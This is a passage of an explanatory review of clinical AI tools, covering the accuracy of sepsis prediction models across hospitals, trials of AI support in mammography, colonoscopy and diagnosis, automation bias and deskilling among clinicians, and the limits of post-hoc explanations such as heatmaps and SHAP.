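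The model's accuracy probably dropped because it had learned to detect doctors' suspicions of sepsis. Its inputs included antibiotics, and doctors order antibiotics and blood cultures when they already think a patient may be septic. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the data probably encoded this suspicion unintentionally. Part of the drop may instead be due to patients' records containing less information early in a stay. Whatever the cause, poor accuracy at that stage is a serious fault because a sepsis warning is most useful early.

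Doctors everywhere order tests when they are worried, so this shortcut, unlike the portable X-ray machine, does not depend on one hospital's habits. A model that relied on those orders could look accurate in repeated external tests and still only alert doctors to patients they were already treating.

### Why results vary between hospitals

Later studies of the first model found poor accuracy elsewhere too, though not everywhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies and obtained an AUROC of 0.65. Nearly all the variation in their results reflected real differences between sites or methods rather than chance. Epic responded, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the research concerned its first-generation models, and that it too advises customers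 to validate and customise models locally.

One of the three studies compared nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. A fast heart rate stands out in someone who came in with a urinary infection, but many patients on a cancer ward have one for reasons other than sepsis.

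This complicates the earlier calculation, which kept sensitivity and specificity fixed while the sepsis rate halved. A lower sepsis rate reduces the PPV, but patients with sepsis may also be easier to distinguish from those without it, which would raise the PPV. A hospital can only tell which effect is larger from its own figures.

### The newer Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Each site had tuned the model before switching it on. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's alert threshold to give a sensitivity of 60%.

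| Health system | Sepsis rate among patients analysed | AUROC | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | PPV | Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

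The new model was better at every site than the old one, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. The new model also held up much better when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.90. Epic appears to have largely removed the shortcut. Dutta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, although in their data the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

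The sites still differed a great deal. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught as large a share of septic patients as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or flood its staff with alerts. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. It still had a higher PPV than Michigan, where sepsis was more than twice as common, because it had far fewer false alarms among patients without sepsis.

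PPV remained low at all four. The last column counts every score above the threshold as an alert. By that measure, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. Counting over the whole hospital stay lowers this to between four and eight, which may be tolerable if the alert only adds a patient to a watchlist.

The sensitivity figure also excludes patients who became septic in the first hour without a blood count available, because the model is unreliable that early without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all septic cases. If they count as missed, the sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%.

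Another weakness is that staff could see the alerts during the test. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert itself could make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that sepsis rates did not change after the switch. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff, and their AUROC of 0.89 was within the same range, so the effect is probably small.

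As of August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the original model, while 95 healthcare organisations with a total of 731 hospitals used the new version for live predictions.

### Sepsis Watch

Duke University's Sepsis Watch still performed well when researchers tested it in another health system. Its developers trained it on patients at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina from 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.906 to 0.960 on 205,005 encounters at four Ohio emergency departments run by the community health system Summa Health.

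The definition of sepsis may have helped Sepsis Watch. It required abnormal vital signs or blood results, evidence of organ damage and an order for a blood culture, and did not use billing codes. The setting was also favourable, because the study covered only patients who came through an emergency department, and their first 36 hours. Epic's newer model also did best at the two health systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Its AUROCs there, 0.90 and 0.92, are a fairer comparison for Sepsis Watch than the earlier Epic model's 0.63 from 2021, which covered whole hospital stays.

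The test was retrospective, and it was less independent than the Michigan study of Epic's model because most of its authors worked at Duke. It still shows that a model can keep its accuracy in a different state, several years after its training data end.

High AUROCs did not prevent false alarms. The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, by Valan, Prakash and colleagues, reports a PPV between 16% and 24% at 60% sensitivity, similar to that of Epic's newer model. The site with the highest AUROC had the lowest PPV.

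### What one clinician can see

Nurses and doctors see these tools' alerts one at a time, but most studies count each hospital stay once. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared both methods in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area and the untuned version of Epic's newer model. When they counted each stay once, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they checked each prediction against what happened in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and false alerts rose to 24 for every true one.

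Counting by stay makes the model look more accurate than it is in several ways. It ignores false alerts from days before a patient developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, so the model has less time to raise a false alarm about them. Local tuning would probably improve the result. In the four-site study, the AUROC for individual predictions over 12 hours was between 0.75 and 0.85.

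Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, and Wong and colleagues recommend doing so. In the Boston data, muting repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the AUROC to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

Anand Habib, a physician who wrote a commentary on the 2021 study, described one of his patients, whose lung disease caused breathlessness and a rapid heart rate. Two or three times a day, the record system flagged that the man might be septic, and Habib thought the warnings left nurses wondering whether they were failing the patient.

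Habib could tell that these alerts were wrong, but he could not have worked out the model's accuracy from them. With a PPV of 12%, there is a 28% chance that ten alerts about ten different patients will all be false. A nurse who had that experience might reasonably conclude that the tool was useless, while a colleague who saw two true alerts in her first five would think it excellent. Over months they could each form a fair idea of the PPV, but they would still know almost nothing about the sensitivity, because a missed case produces no alert. Staff who see a patient become septic without an alert have no reason to connect him with the 444 others.

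Treatment also makes it harder to tell whether an alert was correct. If a doctor gives antibiotics after an alert and the patient stays well, either the alert was false or the treatment worked. Sánchez distinguishes outputs that plainly contradict the patient's condition, which clinicians can recognise at the bedside, from a loss of accuracy across a whole population, which routine use of the Epic model did not reveal.

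A clinician's own experience is therefore a weak basis for trusting or distrusting such a tool. Someone has to count the alerts and the missed cases over thousands of hospital stays, first in a silent trial before the tool goes live and then through continued monitoring. A clinician has good reason to ask whether anyone has done this at her hospital, and what they found, before she relies on an alert.

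## Do clinicians decide better with AI, and what happens when it is wrong?

Even an accurate tool helps patients only if clinicians make better decisions with it than without it. Researchers can test this by studying clinicians and the tool together, preferably in trials that randomly assign patients or doctors to groups with or without AI. Large randomized trials have found clear benefits in cancer screening, but trials in open-ended diagnosis, where a doctor has to work out what might be wrong with a patient, are smaller and have had more mixed results.

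### Breast screening and colonoscopy

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The software assigned each examination to one or two readers and helped them find suspicious areas. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and that their reading workload was 44% lower.

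Those extra cancers would be less impressive if radiologists had also missed more of the fast-growing ones. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI support "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. They could, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18. That range includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

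Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, while sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Sensitivity here means the share of screen-detected and interval cancers combined that were found at screening. Most of the difference comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. A later screening round might have caught some of the extra cancers in time, and others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so we don't yet know how many women the AI helped.

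MASAI also compared two ways of running a screening programme, rather than the same radiologists with and without software. Much of the saved work probably came from having one reader instead of two for many mammograms.

In colonoscopy, a doctor watches live video of the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the screen. Sánchez describes a 685-patient trial by Repici and colleagues in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients examined with the software and 40.4% of those examined without it. The gain was mostly in growths under 10 millimetres, and the researchers did not follow patients to see whether fewer of them developed cancer.

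### Open-ended diagnosis

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of an LLM in diagnosis, which was run in late 2023. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. All of the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

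GPT-4 is now several generations old, but doctors may still fail to benefit from a newer model that outscores them. The doctors in the trial may not have benefited because they wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone. The doctors may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The trial did not test either explanation.

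A later trial on the same six cases suggests that how doctors use the model matters. In *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 doctors used a specially instructed version of GPT-4 that assessed each case, compared its assessment with the doctor's, pointed out disagreements and criticised both assessments. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion before answering averaged 85%, while those who answered first, then saw its opinion and could revise, averaged 82%. Doctors without AI averaged 75%, and the model alone averaged 87%.

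Total scores did not differ significantly by whether the AI or the doctor went first, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of three points. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient.

The 75% is a weak baseline because, according to the trial's 2025 preprint, it comes from the first answers of doctors who then saw the AI's opinion. These doctors may have tried less hard at first because they could revise their answers, and a second look might have improved some answers even without AI.

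Letting the doctor go first also made the AI's opinion less independent. Although the researchers had told the model to assess the case before considering the doctor's answer, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases. When the model had not seen a doctor's answer, the figure was 3%. A doctor who takes that agreement as independent confirmation will be more confident than she should be.

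*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used spoken consultations instead of written cases. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with a patient simulated by an LLM. In about half of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors' final list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, which biased the comparison in its favour. One of the authors is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

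### The cost of ignoring good advice

Newer models have beaten doctors by wide margins when each works alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises an August essay in the medical journal *JAMA* that collects such results. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine doctors, tested on 302 of the same cases, did so in 15.9%. A Microsoft system solved difficult cases about four times as often as doctors did, but those doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

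Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested the model on the charts of real emergency patients, and Dose of AI's *the proof problem* reports that it outperformed physicians there too. One of the researchers said it was still unclear how to bring such a model into clinical work in a way that improves care. OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning* warns that a model can name the right diagnosis and still recommend unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

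Doctors lose more by ignoring a model when the model is more accurate. If the o3 figures held for a single set of cases, the model would be right and the doctor wrong in at least 44 cases out of 100. The dermatologists described earlier took correct advice in only 10% of the cases they had first got wrong. Doctors who behaved the same way with o3 would gain four or five correct diagnoses per 100 cases and miss about 40 others that the model got right.

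Ezekiel Emanuel and his three co-authors go further in the *JAMA* essay, arguing that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who supervises it will tend to make the results worse. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, which found that combining people and AI improved results when people were better than AI, but did worse than AI alone when AI was better. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of the four have commercial interests in medical AI. In Everett and colleagues' trial, however, the doctors with AI scored close to the model alone, so a well-designed way of working may remove much of the loss.

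Radiologists can also fail to benefit from good AI advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI had a higher AUROC than 78% of them, but their average accuracy did not improve when they could see its output. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, attributed this to the radiologists giving the output too little weight. AI helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's prediction was high-confidence, and it did harm when the AI's prediction was uncertain. He proposed that AI read the cases where its confidence is high and that clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are uncertain.

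### Results in ordinary clinics

In a clinic, unlike in a written case, somebody has to find the relevant facts. The largest trial of an LLM in everyday care took place at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya and built GPT-4o into its record system. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors there, typed their notes as usual while the model checked them in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant that something in the notes looked wrong or harmful. Michigan Public (2026) spoke to a user named Njeri, who credits the tool with helping her catch a child's condition that a specialist later confirmed. Otherwise, she said, the child "would have just gone home".

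Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested how often such catches changed the outcome. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) was also consistent with no effect. With so few failures, the trial could rule out a large benefit but not a small one.

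A panel reviewed 2,000 of the officers' records and more often found the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI. An earlier study in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Some of that study's authors work for OpenAI.

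The panel in Agweyu and colleagues' trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases. At most 195 of these were cases where the officer followed the advice fully, so in at least 521 the officer followed it only partly or not at all. If the panel was right, under-reliance was a much bigger problem than over-reliance.

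*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Nigeria, gives reason to doubt such panels. In the study, 21 health workers wrote care plans for 660 patients, revising each plan after reading an LLM's comments. A doctor examined and treated the same patient, then compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Academic doctors, who saw only the records, also compared some of the plans.

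The academic doctors preferred the plans written with AI, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The effect on laboratory tests was also mixed. AI led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add urine infection and anaemia tests that came back negative. An LLM can make notes more complete and consistent without having any information about what the health worker failed to ask, and a reviewer who sees only the notes lacks that information too.

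The LLM made an average of 3.75 suggestions per patient, and these were about as likely to move health workers' tests and prescriptions away from the doctor's choices as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. The doctors could be wrong, so agreement with them is an imperfect standard, but the results cast doubt on the common assumption that a human in charge will filter out a model's bad advice.

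### When the advice is wrong

To measure automation bias, researchers usually insert errors on purpose, since a good tool makes too few to study. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

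According to Sánchez, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. Even the most experienced group therefore misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. These gaps include both the benefit of right suggestions and the harm of wrong ones, so they overstate how much a wrong suggestion lowers accuracy compared with no suggestion.

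Unlike Dratsch and colleagues' study, an eye-tracking study compared readers' performance with and without AI. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms both ways. On cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Where they looked on the image changed only when the AI was wrong. The researchers had included an unusually large number of AI errors, but the fall is hard to dismiss because the same readers found many of these cancers without AI.

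LLMs can mislead doctors in the same way. In the Pakistani trial mentioned earlier, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT; about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% for doctors offered sound advice and 73.3% for those offered the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Because the flawed advice had errors on only half of the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

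The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show that the course was useless, since untrained doctors might have done worse. It does show that such a course is not enough protection against flawed AI advice. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice that a tool is wrong once they see how their patients fare. Its two experiments involved a total of 223 self-reported physicians recruited online. Each participant treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. After each decision, the participant learned whether the patient had recovered.

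| | Recovered with drug | Recovered without drug | Patients given the drug: labelled high / low | Participants' rating of the drug: labelled high / low | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | 70% | 20% | 89% / 56% | 70 / 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2 (118 physicians) | 70% | 70% | 78% / 37% | 68 / 47 | 0 |

Following the labels made it harder for participants to notice that the labels were wrong. In the second experiment, participants treated about 23 of the 30 patients labeled "high", and most of those treated recovered. To discover that the drug did nothing, participants had to compare these patients with the seven or so untreated ones, most of whom also recovered.

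The labels account for only part of the mistake. Participants also rated the useless drug 47 for patients who were supposedly less sensitive to it, and people often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI was reasonable for someone who knew nothing about the disease. Real doctors know more, but they rarely see 60 outcomes in a row.

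Some of what researchers call automation bias has little to do with automation. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases, so hiding that advice comes from an AI would probably not protect against its errors.

Doctors also make many of the same mistakes without AI. In the Spanish simulation, Cusacovich and colleagues recorded the assistant's suggestions even when the doctor could not see them. When the leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations where they saw it and 38.8% where they did not. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. Counting every shared mistake as automation bias would have more than tripled the estimate of that bias.

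### Losing skills

Doctors who come to depend on AI may also get worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced software for spotting adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

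A fall of six percentage points in three months is large for experienced specialists, and chance is an unlikely explanation. But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign anyone at random. The later patients may have been healthier, especially if doctors chose to use the software on those more likely to have adenomas. The season or other changes at the clinics could also have contributed. The fall remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can only account for recorded differences.

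Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive when it was off rather than less skilled, in which case a reminder could help more than retraining. Sánchez suggests that hospitals regularly check how clinicians perform without AI, though nobody yet knows how often they would need to. A follow-up over several years, with some doctors assigned to work without the software for regular periods, would give a better answer.

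### Weighing benefit against harm

MASAI enrolled more than 100,000 women, while the experiments on wrong advice involved between 10 and 223 clinicians, and no patient's care depended on their answers. The large trials also measure the harm along with the benefit. If Swedish radiologists missed some cancers because the software had not marked them, those cancers could appear later as interval cancers, but the AI group had no more interval cancers than the group screened without AI.

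The experiments measure what happens when AI is wrong, but not how often it is wrong. The eye-tracking figures illustrate why that frequency matters. Suppose readers always lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on cancers that the AI misses. If the AI misses a share m of cancers, readers must gain more than 32 × m / (1 − m) points on the rest for AI to do more good than harm.

| Share of cancers the AI misses | Loss across all cancers | Gain needed on the other cancers to break even |
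|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 3.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 30% | 9.6 points | 13.7 points |
| 50% | 16 points | 32 points |

AI could easily do more harm than good at the error rates in these experiments, where it was wrong in 30% of the test suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' study and in half of the cases for the misled group in Pakistan. A tool that misses 5% of cancers would need to help only a little with the rest to do more good than harm. High error rates may also make each error look less harmful than it would be in practice. People who often see a tool fail may start to check it, but a radiologist who has seen 500 correct results in a row has little reason to look closely at the next one.

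Good trial results therefore apply only to a tool that works as well as it did in the trial. If a hospital installs a tool that performs much worse on its own patients, as the original Epic Sepsis Model did at Michigan, the experiments on wrong advice are a better guide to what will happen. For LLMs, even the normal error rate is in dispute. The Kenyan panel found fault with only 4% of the advice attached to red alerts, whereas the Nigerian suggestions were about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's choices as towards them.

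Most of the trials would also have missed serious but uncommon harm. Agweyu and colleagues recorded six deaths and 27 hospital admissions and found no sign that the AI had caused any of them, but they warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Is advice more useful when it is cheap to check?

Sánchez's explanation for why AI has helped more in screening than in diagnosis is that its output is easier to check in screening. A doctor can easily check a spot that software marks on a mammogram or a bowel wall by looking at it, but checking an LLM's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as working one out from scratch. Clinicians who cannot tell good advice from bad gain little from a model that is usually right, which fits the Nigerian health workers well.

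Other results fit less well. Everett and colleagues and Cusacovich and colleagues also studied open-ended diagnosis and found gains of between 7 and 12 points, although Sánchez treats Goh and colleagues' trial as the only randomised one on the subject. In MASAI, part of the benefit came without any checking, because the software sorted the mammograms so that many had only one reader. The radiologists in Dratsch's study could see the whole image but still accepted wrong ratings.

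A narrower version of the idea can explain some of these exceptions. A reader can quickly check a mark on an image, but has to search the entire image to find out whether the software missed something. That would explain why readers did so badly on cancers the AI had missed. An overall rating is also harder to verify than a marked spot. Everett and colleagues' system may have made checking easier by showing the evidence for and against each diagnosis beside the doctor's own reasoning.

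This reasoning could explain almost any result, though, because none of these studies measured how long it takes to check the AI's advice. The screening trials also differ from the diagnostic ones in other ways, including the AI's accuracy, the users' experience and how researchers scored success. A fair test would give doctors the same right and wrong advice on the same cases and vary only the time it takes to verify. If the hypothesis is correct, doctors should reject more of the wrong advice when checking is faster, while still accepting the right advice. Experiments that vary the explanation shown with an AI's output come closest to such a test.

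## Do explanations help clinicians spot AI errors?

In experiments so far, clinicians who saw an AI tool's advice with an explanation were little better at resisting wrong advice than clinicians who saw the advice alone. An explanation could still make the advice quicker to check. For example, a doctor who can see that software diagnosed pneumonia from a patient's bones has a reason to ignore the diagnosis.

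### How explanations work

Some models are interpretable by design. A hospital might predict falls with a points score that gives two points for a previous fall, one for taking a sedative and one for being over 80. A nurse can add up the points herself, so she doesn't need a separate explanation of the score. Small decision trees and linear regression work in a similar way.

Neural networks are too complex for people to follow directly, so developers add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output that other software produces after the prediction. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* points out that anyone who demands an explanation of such a "black box" is currently asking for a post-hoc explanation.

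Heatmaps are the usual post-hoc explanation for medical images. One common method calculates how much the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colours the most influential pixels. The map shows which areas influenced the output but not which features in them mattered, so a red patch on a chest X-ray might reflect fluid in the lung, a rib or a wire lying across the patient. Nicolson and colleagues also cite research showing that many of these methods produce maps that do not depend on the underlying model.

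For laboratory values and vital signs, developers often use feature attributions, which divide a prediction among the inputs. The best-known method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a sepsis model predicts a 5% risk for an average patient and 25% for one with a high lactate and a fast heart rate. It would predict 15% from the lactate alone and 9% from the heart rate alone. Lactate raises the prediction by 10 percentage points if it is added first (from 5% to 15%) and by 16 if it is added second (from 9% to 25%). SHAP averages over both orders, so it attributes 13 points of the 20-point difference to lactate and the other 7 to heart rate.

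These numbers describe only the model. They don't show that lactate made the patient worse, or that the model was right to give it so much weight. If a model had learned to detect doctors' suspicions, as the original Epic Sepsis Model apparently had, an antibiotic order might get a large attribution, and the doctor who placed the order would probably find that reasonable.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared attributions with two other formats, rules and counterfactuals, for a model that predicts whether a ward patient will deteriorate. A rule lists conditions that are enough to keep the model's risk score high, such as a lactate above 1.4 together with fast breathing and a fast heart rate. A counterfactual lists changes that would lower the score. For one patient, these were a slower heart rate, slower breathing, higher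 blood pressure and less supplementary oxygen. Clinicians should not read these changes as treatment advice, because turning down a patient's oxygen could lower her score while endangering her.

Other software explains its output by comparison with stored examples. The model that Nicolson and colleagues gave to sonographers matches parts of a new ultrasound image with parts of images from its training data. It might explain, for example, that a fetus is about 30 weeks old because one region of the image resembles a region in an image of a 30-week fetus. The model uses these matches to reach its estimate, so the explanation is more faithful than most post-hoc explanations. But a neural network computes the resemblance, and the display does not show how the two regions are alike. The four examples on screen also covered only about 80% of the model's reasoning on average.

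An LLM can explain its answer in sentences. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman with a painful blind eye, a mass in the eye socket and many masses in her liver. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed a melanoma of the eye that had spread, and listed its reasons. One reason, under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", was that surgeons had removed the eye to obtain tissue. The case description did not say what the tissue showed, so the surgery did not confirm the diagnosis. A careful reader can notice this mistake by rereading the case, but cannot tell whether it affected the diagnosis, because an LLM's written reasons need not match the computation that produced its answer.

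### Is validation enough?

Clinicians often ask for explanations, and they have to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) distinguishes two positions. On the "Explanation View", a clinician is justified in using a black-box output only if she can get an explanation of it. On the "Validation View", it is enough that the tool has passed the kind of tests medicine requires of drugs and devices.

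Holm defends the Explanation View with an imagined case. An opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts and lists the side effects. She and her doctor are supposed to decide together, but the doctor cannot tell her why the system ranked this operation above the alternatives, only that the system is usually right.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, doubt that current methods can supply what the doctor needs. They argue that a heatmap does not show what mattered in the highlighted area, so the clinician has to guess, and she will tend to assume it was whatever she finds important there. They call this the interpretability gap. They also object that a post-hoc explanation gives a rationale that may not be the real reason for the output, which leaves users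 with a false sense of understanding. They recommend rigorous validation in many different populations instead, though they still see a use for explanations in developing models.

Holm replies that a simplified account can be a genuine explanation, much as the ideal gas law helps people understand real gases without describing them exactly. The gas law can do this because physicists know when it holds and roughly how far off it is. Holm accepts that explanations of AI do not yet meet this standard.

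In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended validation by pointing to treatments that medicine already accepts without understanding them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote calls this a consistency argument because it holds AI to the same standard of evidence as other medical interventions. London adds that convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false.

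Holm agrees that a validated output is sometimes enough, but not when the choice depends on what the patient values. This seems a sound objection to bare recommendations, but it is less clear that a post-hoc explanation would help. A doctor who cannot explain how lithium works can still tell a patient how people fared with and without it. The woman with breast cancer needs to know her chances of survival and the likely side effects with each operation, and a list of the inputs that influenced the ranking would include neither.

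Another weakness of the comparison with drugs is that a model's accuracy can change from one hospital to the next, while an aspirin tablet is the same in all of them. But that is a reason to validate models locally, which supports Ghassemi and colleagues' recommendation.

A better argument for interpretable models is that they can expose errors that validation misses. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated patients with asthma as less likely than others to die of pneumonia. The prediction fitted the records because hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. Testing the model against recorded deaths would not have revealed a problem. But a hospital that used the score to decide who could safely go home would have endangered people with asthma. Caruana and colleagues preferred a more transparent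 model, even if it was somewhat less accurate, because they could correct the weight it gave to asthma.

The researchers who found the fault were examining a whole model, whereas a clinician sees one explanation for one patient, usually in a hurry, and may not be able to find such a fault.

### Experiments with images

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model. They surveyed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The survey described patients with acute respiratory failure, showed their chest X-rays and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each to be the cause. Participants judged two cases without AI and six with it. For three of those six, the researchers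 used models they had deliberately biased, including one that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps.

Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. This last difference, 2.3 points after rounding, could easily be due to chance. Its confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so heatmaps may have slightly increased the loss of accuracy or prevented more than half of it.

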